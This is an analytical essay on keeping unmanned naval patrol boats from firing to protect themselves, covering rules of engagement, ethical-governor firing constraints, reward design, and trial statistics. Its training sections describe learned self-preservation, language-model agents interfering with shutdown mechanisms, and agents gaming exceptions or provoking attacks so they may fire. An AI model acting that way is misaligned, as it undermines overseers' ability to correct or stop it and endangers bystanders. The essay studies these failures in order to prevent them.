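The early steps should overlap, because there may be little time. A boat approaching at 30 knots from 3 km away arrives in just over three minutes. If the patrol boat immediately turns away at 20 knots, the gap closes at only 10 knots, which gives the operator nearly ten minutes. A patrol boat guarding a harbour entrance may not be able to leave it, so its commander has to decide before the patrol whether it may withdraw.

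Erasing data too early would also reduce the patrol boat's time on patrol. If it wiped its codes whenever a fisherman came close, it would spend much of its time returning to port. The navy could reduce this problem by keeping few secrets aboard and making the codes easy to reload.

Warnings work better if fishermen know what to expect. The U.S. government's *U.S. Commentaries on the Guiding Principles* (2020) lists notices to mariners among the precautions for autonomous weapons, along with monitoring the weapon and having it deactivate itself. A notice could tell fishermen where the boats patrol and which radio channel to use, and tell them to stop or turn away if their radio is broken.

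The words "merely to save itself" describe a motive, which software cannot easily check. It can check whether one of the permitted reasons to fire applies: the contact has committed a hostile act, the human-life exception applies, or a person has ordered an attack on a target that the boat has positively identified. If none of these is true, the software blocks the shot, whatever prompted it.

The order also has to define a hostile act narrowly. Gunfire at the boat counts. Ramming counts only after impact, because a collision course is only a sign of intent. Ignoring a warning or locking a radar on to the boat does not count. Boarding the boat or attaching a tow line should not count either, because fishermen may do that to a vessel that looks abandoned. This would make theft easier, but a navy that wants to prevent it can send people to recover the boat.

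### When people are in danger

The human-life exception needs its own paragraph in the order, for example:

9. The patrol boat may fire before a hostile act if an attack is more likely than not, if it would probably kill or seriously injure someone before anyone else could protect them, and if nothing less than lethal force would prevent this.

The exception should cover anyone, including foreign civilians. Leys doesn't specify whose "human life" his version protects, and one of his examples is an artillery battery preparing to fire on a populated area. But the people must be identifiable and in danger now. The exception would cover the crew of a ship behind the patrol boat, but not sailors who may use the same channel next week.

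Software needs a more exact test than "before anyone else could protect them". The software could count anyone the contact could reach within two minutes, which is one nautical mile at 30 knots. A time limit is better than a fixed distance because it adjusts to the contact's speed. Two minutes is just an example, and the navy should base the limit on how long the endangered crew would need to defend themselves or move. The software should also count anyone close enough for an explosion at the patrol boat to hurt them.

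Some people depend on the machine without being near the attacker. If the patrol boat is rescuing airmen from the water, its loss could kill them an hour later. The operator should be able to add them to a list of protected people, and the entry should expire when the rescue ends.

The evidence has to support several claims at once. Suppose the software is 80 percent sure that the contact is attacking, 80 percent sure that people are nearby, and 80 percent sure that the attack would reach them. If these estimates are independent, the chance that all three are true is only 51 percent. At 60 percent each, it falls to 22 percent. The rule that an attack on people must be more likely than not should apply to this combined probability. The presence of people is the easiest of the three to confirm, so the software should require a radio reply, a clear image or an operator's confirmation.

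### How a broad reading would swallow the rule

A lawyer could defeat the order without changing its text by treating the patrol boat as part of the unit that US commanders must defend. Any threat to the empty boat would then allow early fire. The order must therefore state that unmanned systems do not count as units or friendly forces, and someone senior enough to limit a commander's duty to defend the unit must sign it.

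US policy already gives autonomous weapons wide latitude to defend machines. The Department of Defense normally requires senior officials to approve an autonomous weapon before development and again before it enters service. Its 2023 directive exempts operator-supervised weapons that defend unmanned vehicles and vessels against "materiel targets" (equipment, not people). Scharre (2023), in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*, noted that this exemption oddly lacks a limit found in the matching one for crewed sites and platforms, which covers only attacks that are urgent or large enough to overwhelm the defences.

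This exemption removes a review but does not authorise any particular shot, since the law and the rules of engagement still apply. However, a fishing boat is equipment, and destroying it would probably kill the four people aboard. The hold-fire order should therefore depend on whether a shot is likely to kill someone, however the target is classified.

Commanders could also stretch the human-life exception. Almost every military machine protects someone eventually, so a commander who counts future benefits could always find people in danger. Or a commander could keep a crewed launch beside each patrol boat, which would put people at risk and allow early fire on every patrol. The order should forbid stationing people near a machine to invoke the exception.

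Another loophole would be to count an order to deploy a weapon as a human decision to attack. Work (2021) argued in *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* that a weapon may select and attack targets without further oversight when its actions follow from a deliberate human decision to carry out a lawful attack. Work, a former deputy defense secretary, was thinking of weapons such as a bomb that releases 40 submunitions over enemy vehicles, where supervising each one would be impractical. Sending a boat on patrol is not a decision to attack whoever approaches it, and an officer should not be able to authorise such attacks in advance just by sending it out.

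### Arkin's ethical governor

Arkin's research group designed software that could enforce an order like this. *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems*, by Arkin, Ulam and Wagner, describes an "ethical governor", named after the device that kept James Watt's steam engines running within safe limits. The governor is a firing constraint, meaning a separate software check that can block a shot. When another part of the robot's software proposes a lethal action, the governor checks it before it reaches the weapon.

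The design assumes that the robot's sensors assign each object a class, such as combatant or noncombatant, and a certainty, λ. Before the mission, people set a minimum certainty, τ, for each class. If λ is below τ, the robot is not allowed to attack, but it can move or look again to raise λ.

The governor then applies constraints, each with a written explanation and a logical condition. A prohibition blocks a shot when its condition is true, for example when a target has been identified and is near a cultural landmark. An obligation calls for a shot when its condition is true, as in an order to attack enemy convoys. Prohibitions can come from the laws of war or the rules of engagement, but obligations come only from the rules of engagement.

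Prohibitions based on the laws of war stay in long-term memory from one mission to the next, and changing them requires special "two-key" permission. Short-term memory holds the rules for the current mission. The software keeps turning its sensor data into statements such as "the target is inside the permitted area" and checking them against the active constraints. A shot can go ahead only if:

λ ≥ τ, no prohibition is true, and at least one obligation is true.

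The governor also compares weapons and aim points to find the pair that would do the least unintended harm. If even that harm is too great for the target's importance, it blocks the shot and reports the reason so that the robot or its operator can make another plan.

This structure suits the strict hold-fire rule because the robot cannot fire without an obligation to do so. If nobody writes an obligation to defend the machine, it will not shoot to save itself. A navy should still add an explicit prohibition to long-term memory:

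Block the shot if there is NO hostile act AND NO qualifying danger to people AND NO ordered attack on an identified target.

If a commander added an obligation to defend the boat for a single mission, the prohibition would still apply, because a prohibition always overrides an obligation.

The human-life exception is harder to fit into Arkin's design, which sets a minimum certainty for each class before the mission, because the patrol boat needs a lower minimum when people are in danger. Developers would have to add a second minimum and a condition for switching to it. A mistake in that condition could apply the lower minimum to every fishing boat the patrol boat meets.

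The researchers built a prototype and tested it in a simulator called MissionLab, using a simulated drone and invented figures for its weapons. They set the drone's other software to attack any enemy it identified, so that the governor would have attacks to block. In one scenario, the drone found enemy soldiers at a funeral, and the governor stopped the attack because the cemetery counted as a cultural landmark. In another, an enemy convoy was close to a hospital, an apartment building and a taxi. The governor rejected aim points that would have damaged either building and selected one that might have killed people in the taxi.

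These scenarios show that the logic could block or redirect a shot when the software already had the right information. They did not test whether the software could identify people correctly, and Arkin and colleagues acknowledged that the accuracy they assumed was "beyond the state-of-the-art in most situations". They also left open how the software would combine its own observations with outside intelligence. In both scenarios, the software assigned high confidence to its identification of the enemy and nothing threatened the drone, so the scenarios are not evidence that a machine would hold fire against an ambiguous contact and accept its own destruction.

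### When communications fail

An attacker may jam the patrol boat's radio link before approaching. The Department of Defense's original 2012 directive covered lost communications for semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that an operator has selected. If such a weapon was on an unmanned platform and lost contact, it could not start choosing its own targets. The 2023 version dropped this rule. It requires weapons to complete an attack within the time, area and other limits that commanders intended, and otherwise to stop or get further instructions from an operator.

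| | 2012 directive | 2023 directive | Draft order for the patrol boat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost communications | Semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms may not choose new targets. | There is no specific clause. A weapon that cannot finish an attack as intended must stop or ask an operator. | Losing contact gives the boat no new permission to fire. |
| Defending crewed sites and platforms | Supervised weapons may attack targets other than people to stop urgent or overwhelming attacks. | Similar weapons need no senior review, and may be located away from the site they defend. | Firing before a hostile act requires the human-life exception. |
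| Defending unmanned vehicles and vessels | Autonomous weapons need senior approval. | Supervised weapons may attack equipment without senior review. | The boat may not use lethal force against an ambiguous contact. |

The directive's 2023 wording leaves it unclear whether a jammed patrol boat is exempt from review. Scharre notes that a weapon with any autonomous mode now needs a review unless an exemption applies. The exemption for defending unmanned vessels covers "operator-supervised" weapons, which the directive defines as those designed to let an operator intervene. A boat may meet that definition in port but have no effective supervision at sea once someone jams it.

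When the boat loses contact, its software should also give less weight to an unanswered radio call. If jamming affects the whole area, fishermen cannot answer the radio either, so their silence is almost no evidence of their intentions. The boat should rely on lights and sound instead, and withdraw if it can.

If the human-life exception ended whenever communications failed, attackers could remove a crewed ship's protection by jamming. A better rule would let the endangered crew, who are close by, authorise a shot by short-range radio or a light signal. If that fails too, the exception should continue only for people the operator had listed before losing contact. Some people nearby would lose protection, but otherwise an isolated machine would decide whom to defend.

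Designers may find these limits expensive. Work recalls the Low-Cost Autonomous Attack System, a weapon that could search 62 square miles for missile launchers. It succeeded in tests, but the Pentagon never put it into service because leaders worried that it would hit the wrong targets, especially if it searched for longer or over a wider area. A data link would have let an operator intervene but would have raised the cost and given an enemy something new to attack.

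### Missile attacks and troops nearby

A mass missile attack leaves too little time for an operator to approve each shot. Work describes automatic modes in the Aegis and Patriot systems for attacks that would overwhelm their crews. The strict hold-fire rule allows an unmanned ship to use such a mode against missiles.

The system could mistake an aircraft for a missile, as the Patriot did in 2003. Orders for an unmanned ship can require stronger evidence before firing than orders for a crewed one. The ship's commander should turn on automatic mode only for a limited time and area, after checking for friendly and civilian aircraft. In that mode, the system should fire only at objects whose speed, size and path no crewed aircraft in the area could match. Firing at the aircraft or boats that launched the missiles should require a separate decision, because they may have people aboard.

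A machine guarding troops could usually fire under the human-life exception, so the hold-fire rule would change little unless commanders placed the machine farther from the troops. Suppose a checkpoint robot stands 300 metres in front of the soldiers, far enough to protect them from a car bomb. If a car reaches the robot and explodes, only the robot is lost. If the car passes the robot at 50 km/h, the soldiers still have about 20 seconds to respond. The robot could inspect most cars without anyone shooting. A narrow street may not allow that much distance, and the soldiers should then control the robot's gun under their own rules of engagement.

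### Attackers who pose as fishermen

Under the draft order, attackers who behave like fishermen may get close enough to destroy the patrol boat. Additional Protocol I forbids killing, injuring or capturing an adversary by pretending to be a civilian, but the attackers might not break that rule by blowing up an empty boat.

A navy that loses a boat this way should first keep its boats farther from fishing grounds and ask local fishermen to report strangers. If the losses become intolerable, the official who issued the order could suspend it for a fixed time and area. The navy will be tempted instead to count behaviour such as ignoring a warning as a hostile act, but an open suspension is easier to question and reverse than a definition of "hostile act" that grows after every attack.

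Deception can also make innocent people look hostile. Leys imagines a radar-hunting Harpy drone striking a civilian building because someone had put a targeting radar on the roof. Someone could hide a similar radar on a trawler without telling all of its crew. The draft order protects the crew because it does not count a radar lock as a hostile act.

Gunfire is harder to handle because an attacker could shoot from behind a fishing boat, and the patrol boat might fire back at the wrong people. The software should require at least two kinds of sensor, such as a microphone and an infrared camera, to trace the shots to the same contact before the boat fires back. If they don't, the patrol boat should keep holding fire, even though someone is shooting at it.

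### From crisis to war

When a crisis becomes a war, the patrol boat may receive permission to attack identified enemy vessels. It also needs a signal when the war ends. Leys proposed a "jus ad bellum switch", named after the Latin term for the law on starting wars, which would indicate to a weapon whether hostilities were under way. In Leys's example, an enemy has destroyed the satellites a country uses to control its unmanned submarines. The country can still reach the submarines by very low frequency radio, which carries little information but enough to show whether the war continues. During the war, a submarine could torpedo an enemy destroyer it encountered. Afterwards, it could fire only if the destroyer posed an immediate threat.

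If even that signal failed, an automatic shut-off would take effect after a set time, such as 72 hours, without confirmation that the war was continuing. The submarine would stay on alert but stop looking for targets, and would return to the stricter peacetime standard for self-defence. The 2023 directive also sets limits on time and area, though it does not require this mechanism. Leys proposed the switch and shut-off in a law journal but did not build or test them.

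Leys's peacetime setting is still looser than the strict hold-fire rule. Its duty to accept the first strike applies to swarms, so a lone submarine could apparently sink a threatening destroyer, with its whole crew, to save itself. For the patrol boat, the peacetime setting should be the draft order.

The switch should also leave the hold-fire order for ambiguous contacts unchanged. War adds enemy forces to the list of targets the patrol boat may attack after identifying them, but it does not make the four people in the small boat any less likely to be fishermen.

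Leys accepts that an enemy might hack the switch, and that a machine might hold back when firing would be lawful and useful. A navy could lose its machines, and perhaps people who rely on them, because of a false report of peace, but a false report of war could start a war. The boat should therefore require stronger proof to switch to war than to switch to peace, and return to peace if the proof expires. A patrol boat close to its own coast could check every few hours, since it has less reason than a submarine to be out of contact for three days.

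## Training a machine that does not protect itself by force

An order to accept destruction is easier to enforce if the machine has no tendency to protect itself. Supporters of the strict hold-fire rule tend to assume it has none, because a machine has no fear and no wish to live. That assumption is sound for hand-written software, which has only the priorities its programmers gave it. A patrol boat running such software will not fire to save itself unless someone has written a routine that makes it do so.

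Developers can also train software instead of writing out its decisions. In reinforcement learning, the software tries actions in a simulator, receives points for the results and gradually changes to score more. A destroyed boat can earn no more points, so if shooting first keeps the boat afloat, training may teach the software to shoot first, even though nobody asked for that.

### Survival as a means to other goals

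Omohundro (2008) argued in *The Basic AI Drives* that advanced AI systems of any design would develop certain "drives", tendencies that appear unless designers counteract them. One of these drives is self-protection. A system that has stopped working cannot reach its goals, so almost any goal gives it a reason to keep working.

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) formalised this idea in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They studied simplified worlds in which destruction is permanent and leads to only one outcome, while survival leads to many. For every scoring system that makes destruction the best outcome, swapping the points between outcomes produces at least one that makes survival better. Most scoring systems therefore favour survival. In the video game Pac-Man, for example, most scoring systems would make it best to avoid the ghosts, including some that look nothing like the game's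 own.

The proofs cover only agents that act optimally in a finite, fully visible world, and trained software rarely acts optimally. *The Veto Variable* (2026) notes that Turner has since argued that trained systems do not optimise reward. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) objects to a further step, from systems that keep their options open to systems that take power from humanity. A navy's concern is a smaller step, from keeping a boat afloat to firing a gun it already carries. Simple systems can take steps of this kind. In a small grid-world test, *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019) found that a standard reward-trained agent failed a task that required it to leave its off-switch alone.

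### A patrol worth 100 points

Suppose developers give the patrol boat 100 points for finishing a patrol and take away 200 for killing an innocent contact. They include no term for the boat's own loss. The boat then meets an ambiguous contact that it cannot escape. If the contact is hostile, firing always stops it and holding fire always means destruction. With p as the probability that the contact is hostile, the expected scores are:

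- Firing: 100 − 200 × (1 − p)
- Holding fire: 100 × (1 − p)

Firing scores higher when p is above two thirds, so well-trained software will fire once it is more than 67 percent certain. The firing-threshold formula gives the same threshold with C = 200 and L = 100. Destruction forfeits the points for the patrol, so the developers have set an own-loss value of 100 without writing one down.

Longer training runs also lower the threshold for firing. If each run lasts 30 patrols, a boat destroyed on the first one forfeits 3,000 points, and the threshold falls to about 6 percent. Lengthening the runs to teach the boat to save fuel would therefore also make it much more likely to shoot.

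Developers usually treat everything after the end of a run as worth zero. *Intentionally-underestimated Value Function at Terminal State for Temporal-difference Learning with Mis-designed Reward* (2023) criticises this practice because zero is not neutral. Software that gains points at every step learns to prolong the run, and software that loses points at every step learns to end it. *DERAIL* (2020) includes two tiny test tasks that expose this bias, one with a reward of +1 per step and the other with −1. A patrol boat that lost a point for every minute of fuel it used, and gained too few for finishing, could learn to get itself sunk.

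### Repaying the boat for its own loss

One fix is to award the boat the forfeited 100 points whenever an attacker destroys it while it is holding fire. Holding fire then scores 100 whether the contact is hostile or innocent. Firing scores 100 only if the contact is certainly hostile, and less otherwise, so the boat gains nothing by shooting first. These points are used only in the simulator, to train the software before the navy uses it.

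Stuart Armstrong proposed a principle called utility indifference in 2010. Under this principle, a system that shuts down receives the reward it would have expected had it kept running. Armstrong and O'Rourke's *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (2017) develops a version for systems whose goals people want to change while they are running. Its "corrective rewards" compensate the system for the reward it expected under the old goal.

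The points awarded when a boat is sunk should therefore equal the points it could have expected to earn if it had not been attacked. If finishing a patrol earns 100 points, a boat with a failing engine and a 40 percent chance of finishing can expect only 40. A flat award of 100 points for being sunk would leave it 60 points better off, and it might learn to look for attackers. Developers could estimate the right amount by copying the simulation when the attacker appears and running the copy without the attacker.

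Designers also have to calculate the compensating reward at the right moment. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) shows that a simple version of utility indifference can leave a system with a reason to avoid its off-switch, because the reward depends on what the system expects once it has reached the switch. Similarly, the patrol boat can expect almost no further points a second before impact, so a reward calculated then would be close to zero, and the boat would again have a reason to shoot.

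Full repayment has the unwanted side effect of removing the boat's incentive to evade. If turning away loses the boat one point for fuel and time, it scores 99 for escaping and 100 for staying and being destroyed. It also has no reason to send its records ashore or erase its codes before it sinks. *Human Control* (2023) describes a similar weakness in theory, that indifferent systems do not prepare for a possible shutdown instruction.

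Repaying slightly less than the full amount makes evasion worthwhile again, but it also restores some of the incentive to shoot. Developers could instead deduct points for any shot that the hold-fire rule forbids, whoever turns out to be in the other boat. The table compares these options for a single patrol. The middle column assumes the autonomous boat cannot escape, and the last column assumes evasion always works and loses one point.

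| Scoring in training | Firing beats holding fire above | Evading beats staying put above |
|---|---|---|
| No term for the boat's loss | 67% | 1% |
| Full repayment of 100 points | Never | Never |
| Repayment of 95 points | 98% | 20% |
| No repayment, but 150 points off for any forbidden shot | Never | 1% |

Penalising the shot looks best here because it leaves the boat a good incentive to stay afloat by other means. But the penalty has to exceed everything the boat could gain by surviving. Over 30 patrols, a 150-point penalty would leave a threshold of 11 percent. If the penalty is enormous, however, software that cannot perfectly distinguish forbidden shots from permitted ones might learn never to fire, even to protect a crewed ship.

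### Limits, rankings and a separate check

Constrained reinforcement learning replaces the fixed penalty with a limit on forbidden shots. Developers might allow one per 1,000 patrols, and the training procedure would raise the penalty until the software stayed within that limit. This saves them from guessing the right penalty, but the limit usually applies to an average. The boat could hold fire on 999 patrols where every contact looked harmless, then fire on the one patrol where a contact looked suspicious, which is the case the rule exists for. The developers should therefore set the limit at zero, or apply it only to encounters where the boat appears to be under threat.

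Ranked objectives are stricter. The software first discards every forbidden shot, then compares the remaining actions by how well they protect the boat and complete the patrol. A high score cannot make a forbidden shot permissible, so developers can safely place a high value on the boat's survival to encourage evasion.

The top objective, however, should rule out particular shots as they arise, rather than minimise the chance of ever firing wrongly. Every patrol carries some risk of a wrong shot, so the best way to minimise that chance is to stay in port. Survival should also not completely outrank the patrol, or the boat will flee from every fishing boat it meets.

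Software trained under either method may still learn to exploit the exceptions. Armstrong and O'Rourke imagine a robot that hands out wristbands to adults at a concert and later earns points by selling drinks to anyone wearing one, so it gives everyone a wristband. A patrol boat might learn to stay near a ferry because the human-life exception would let it fire earlier there. Or it might crowd a fishing boat until someone shoots at it, which would count as a hostile act. Developers should look for such habits in simulation and take points away for bringing people into danger or provoking an attack.

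A separate firing constraint, such as Arkin's ethical governor, does not depend on what the software has learned. The best evidence that such a check can work comes from flying. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026) tested one on the X-62A VISTA, a modified F-16 fighter, in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*. Their software continually predicts whether a preset backup manoeuvre could still return the aircraft to safe flight. As the margin shrinks, it blends the pilot's commands with the backup manoeuvre, and it can override the pilot completely. In 14 test scenarios over five flights, it kept the aircraft within its g-force, altitude and area limits, even when the pilot tried to break them.

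A human flew the aircraft in those tests. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) describes simulations of the same aircraft in which a related safety filter supervised a neural network trained by reinforcement learning.

Blocking a shot is mechanically easier than pulling a jet out of a dive, because the gun only has to not fire. But no instrument can measure whether four people are hostile the way an altimeter measures altitude, so the constraint has to rely partly on estimates. It should compute these itself rather than take them from the trained software. Otherwise, training could push the estimated probability of hostility upwards, because higher estimates would allow shots that save the boat.

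A navy would do best to combine ranked objectives with a separate constraint, and to keep the constraint active during training. Software trained without it might wait to take a shot that the constraint will block, leaving too little time to turn away.

### What trained combat aircraft did

In August 2020, the Pentagon's Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) held the final of its AlphaDogfight Trials. Eight teams had trained software to fly simulated F-16s in close combat. The winner, from the small company Heron Systems, then beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0. The Center for Public Integrity reported that Heron's software flew straight at its opponents while firing, and sometimes veered away within 100 feet of a collision. Air Force and Navy training rules normally keep pilots at least 500 feet apart. The Center explained that the system "isn't constrained by self-preservation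 instincts".

The results suggest a different explanation, that Heron's program learned to protect itself by shooting first. Against other software, it scored 213 kills and lost its own aircraft 16 times. A fight ended when either aircraft was lost, so killing the opponent quickly was also a very good way to survive. The risk of a collision may have had little influence on training. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (Pope, Ide and colleagues, 2021) describes a simulator in which an aircraft lost by taking gun damage or flying too low. The simulator's own scoring counted only damage and had no penalty for a near miss, although teams could add one in training, as Pope and colleagues did for one style of flying. The software also had perfect information about its opponent's position, as *AlphaDogfight Trials* (DeMay, White and colleagues, 2022)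 acknowledges. Heron's program probably took risks that carried no penalty in the simulator.

Pope and colleagues built the runner-up for Lockheed Martin, and their design shows that developers can set a machine's caution directly. The program switched between separately trained styles of flying. In the "conservative shooter" style, the penalty weight for being in the opponent's gunsight was 3 at every distance. In the "aggressive shooter" style, it rose from 2 at long range to 4 close up. The aggressive version took more damaging shots that could leave it open to a counterattack, and did less to avoid distant fire. DeMay and colleagues warned that detailed rewards of this kind tend to encourage behaviour designers did not intend.

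DARPA's Air Combat Evolution programme put trained software aboard the X-62A. The early simulations had no rules against overloading the airframe, and developers added them before live flights, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*. In September 2023 the aircraft flew dogfights against a crewed F-16, with a safety pilot aboard. Breaking Defense's *In a ‘world first,’ DARPA project demonstrates AI dogfighting in real jet* (2024) reported that the team had encoded safety algorithms and that the aircraft never violated human norms for safe flight.

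The X-62A also has a separate safety trip system. An official quoted by the Air Force Research Laboratory said this system lets engineers update the software and fly it again within hours. Quick updates are useful because the software behaved somewhat differently in earlier live flights than in simulation, as DARPA (2023) reported. These limits protect the aircraft and the people flying near it, but they do not cover whom it may shoot.

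More recent air-combat research often makes survival an explicit goal. In *Coordinated Strategies in Realistic Air Combat by Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), an aircraft loses 5 points for crashing or being destroyed and 0.1 for each shot, so one loss is penalised as heavily as 50 shots. *Intent-Context Synergy Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous UAV Decision-Making in Air Combat* (2026) balances a drone's mission against its survival and penalises terminal failure. Such scoring is reasonable against known enemies, but a navy that reused the software on a patrol boat would also adopt a penalty for losing the boat that no commander had chosen. The "survival penalty" in *Evolutionary Enhanced Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Air Combat* (2026) is a better model for the boat because it applies when a missile is approaching and is meant to teach defensive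 manoeuvres, not early shots.

### Language models that avoided shutdown

In experiments in 2025 and 2026, some AI agents built on language models acted to avoid being switched off or replaced. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) describes tests in which some models interfered with a shutdown mechanism while trying to finish a task. In another experiment, by Schlatter and colleagues, models learned partway through a series of questions that requesting the next one would run a script to turn them off, but some managed to answer later questions anyway.

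Reviewers disagree about how much this proves. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) rates the evidence for self-preservation as weakly positive, based on two studies. One of them tested 16 models, but in scenarios where a model could preserve its goal only by acting harmfully, so the models may just have been solving the problem they were given. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) accepts that some leading models resist shutdown in some situations, but argues that most of Schlatter and colleagues' results for twelve other models could count as evidence against widespread resistance.

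These findings are only indirect evidence about weapons. The experiments involved people switching software off, whereas the hold-fire rule concerns attackers destroying a boat, and a language model may not control the boat's gun. In both cases, though, an unfinished task can be enough to make a system avoid being stopped, as it was for the boat that stood to lose 100 points. The findings would be more relevant if a navy used a language model to plan patrols or interpret orders, because the model might interpret the human-life exception broadly in order to finish its patrol.

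### Learning from human crews

Developers can also record what a crew saw and did, and train software to do the same in similar situations. But the recordings show when the crew fired, not why. Sailors may shoot at a fast boat 300 metres away because they would die if it reached them. Software that copies them will fire at the same distance even when its own vessel has nobody aboard.

Some methods try to infer a crew's goals instead of copying its actions, but they can make the same mistake. In the earlier example, a crew of five that valued all lives equally would fire on four people once an attack was more than 44 percent likely. Software could correctly infer that the crew considered losing the boat as bad as five deaths. But in every recording the crew would have died with the boat, so the software cannot determine whether the crew valued the people or the hull. An empty boat given the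 inferred goal would have an own-loss value of five lives.

Software trained by imitation can also learn to protect itself even if no crew demonstrated it. *SQIL* (2019) explains that some imitation methods infer a reward that is always positive during a run and zero after it ends, which inadvertently encourages the software to avoid ending the run.

*Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) describes the closest experiment on copied habits, which trained language models on answers that treated the model's continued operation as worth preserving. In later conversations, the models argued against shutdown or replacement by pointing to losses such as unfinished work. Another set of training answers left out the model's personal stake but still recommended keeping it running. A navy could make a similar mistake if it removed sailors' remarks about fear from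 its recordings but kept the shots they fired early because they were afraid.

Recordings from remote operators would help, because the operators are safe ashore. But they may still shoot to save an expensive boat, and the Uruzgan strike showed that operators in no danger can convince themselves that there is a threat. Developers could instead relabel every early self-defence shot as a mistake and train the software to hold fire. The recordings would still not show what to do next when the contact is 50 metres away and nobody has fired. For that, the navy needs operators to run unmanned boats in exercises under the hold-fire order, trying every alternative to shooting and sometimes letting the boat sink.

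The navy should also keep recordings of uneventful encounters. Navies investigate shootings, so they are more likely to save a recording when a crew fired than when it waited and a fisherman went past. If the software were trained mostly on those saved recordings, far too many of its training examples would end in gunfire.

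## Testing whether the machine will hold fire

Training can give a patrol boat a tendency to protect itself that no commander chose, and reading the software may not reveal it. So the navy has to put the boat in danger many times and record what it does. The navy also has to check that the boat will fire to protect people nearby, because a boat that never fires would obey the strict hold-fire rule but let those people die in an attack.

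### Defining a forbidden shot

Testers should write down what counts as a failure before the first trial, because afterwards everyone involved will have reasons to excuse whatever happened. They could start with the US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, which defines an "unintended engagement" as force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to target. The United States' *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018), a paper for the UN talks, adds that even an attack on an authorised target can be unintended if circumstances have changed, for example because of a ceasefire.

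That definition does not quite fit the rule. If the patrol boat shoots four people on suspicion and they turn out to be bombers, many officers would call the result a success. But the boat has violated its order, and it would have shot fishermen too. For testing, a forbidden shot therefore occurs whenever a command to fire reaches the gun but the contact has committed no hostile act, the human-life exception does not apply, and nobody has ordered an attack on an identified target.

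Testers should determine whether a hostile act occurred from what happened in the scenario rather than from the boat's own records, because a boat that misclassifies a flare as gunfire will always record that it was permitted to shoot. The human-life exception depends on how likely an attack is, so a panel of officers and lawyers should decide in advance whether the evidence in each scenario is strong enough for the exception to apply. If the panel disagrees, testers can still run the scenario but should not count it toward the pass mark.

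### Building ambiguous scenarios

The scenarios should include the boats the navy expects to meet and the mistakes it most fears. The contact might be a fisherman asleep at the wheel, a family whose throttle has jammed open, a crew firing flares to ask for help, or attackers who have hung out nets to look like fishermen. In many trials the attack should be real and succeed, because if the autonomous boat always escapes, the simulator hasn't tested whether it will hold fire when that leads to its own destruction.

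Pairs of scenarios that differ in a single fact are especially useful. For example, a man on the small boat might fire a rifle at the patrol boat in one scenario and fire a flare in the other. If the patrol boat does the same thing both times, it is responding to the wrong evidence.

Paired tests can also reveal whether training has accidentally led the patrol boat's software to put a value on the boat's own loss. Testers can send the same small boat towards the patrol boat near the start of a patrol and near the end, or with and without room to escape. These differences don't change the danger to anyone else, so they should not change whether the patrol boat shoots. If the patrol boat proposes to fire more often when it has more points to lose, that is a problem even if the firing constraint blocks every shot.

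### Testing the parts separately

A boat can pass a full trial by luck, for example by holding fire because it failed to detect the contact. Testers should therefore test perception separately, using recordings with known answers. They can count how often the software mistakes a flare for gunfire and how often it misses people on a nearby ship. They should also check whether its confidence matches its accuracy, and report results separately for conditions such as night and heavy rain.

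Testers can check the firing constraint by bypassing the cameras and feeding it inputs directly. Suppose it has three inputs, for a hostile act, people in danger and an ordered attack, and each can be true, false or missing, which makes 27 combinations. Eight of them contain no "true", and the constraint must block all eight, because a missing report is not permission to fire. The other 19 can go on to further checks, such as whether return fire is still necessary.

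A computer can run all 27 in a moment, but other faults depend on timing, and nobody can try every possible sequence of events. A report of gunfire from ten minutes ago might still be in memory when the next boat arrives, or two messages might arrive in the wrong order.

Formal verification uses mathematics to show that a program meets a written specification for every possible input, including those nobody has tested. Engineers could prove, for example, that the constraint blocks every command to fire while the threat is marked "ambiguous" in its inputs. Such proofs are slow but feasible for small programs. In 2009, researchers in Australia completed one for seL4, an operating system core with about 8,700 lines of code. A firing constraint could be much shorter.

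The proof cannot show that the inputs are right. If the perception software reports gunfire when a fisherman lights a flare, the constraint may allow the shot without violating anything the engineers proved. The engineers also have to assume that the specification matches what the commander meant, that the computer runs the program correctly, and that no other wire leads to the gun, though inspectors can at least check the wiring.

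Engineers can prove limited things about the neural networks that interpret camera images, for instance that small changes to the pixels of one picture will not change its label. But the most important judgement is what the picture shows, and no proof covers that because nobody can specify which pixels mean "fishermen".

Testers should not put too much trust in two layers of protection. Suppose the trained software proposes a forbidden shot in 1 encounter in 100, and the constraint wrongly allows 1 such shot in 1,000. If these errors were independent, the boat would fire a forbidden shot in only 1 encounter in 100,000. But salt on a shared camera lens could cause both to fail at once, and in those conditions the rate might be closer to 1 in 100.

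### How many trials are enough

Testers can then run the complete boat through the scenarios. If its true rate of forbidden shots is r, and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing none in n trials is:

(1 − r)ⁿ

To rule out a given rate of forbidden shots with 95 percent confidence, the navy needs enough trials that a machine with that rate would have at most a 5 percent chance of completing them all without a forbidden shot. For a rate of 1 in 1,000, that takes 2,995 trials. If a machine completes n trials without a forbidden shot, the navy can be 95 percent confident that its rate is below about 3/n.

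| Rate the navy wants to rule out | Trials needed without a forbidden shot | Average forbidden shots in 10,000 contacts at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 100 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 10 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 1 |
| 1 in 195,000 | about 584,000 | 0.05 |

Even after about 3,000 perfect trials, a fleet that meets 10,000 ambiguous contacts a year could still average up to ten forbidden shots a year, which could kill 40 people if each boat carried four. The true rate may be far lower, but the trials would not show it. The navy would need more than half a million trials, as the last row shows, to be 95 percent sure that the rate is low enough for the fleet to probably go a year without a forbidden shot.

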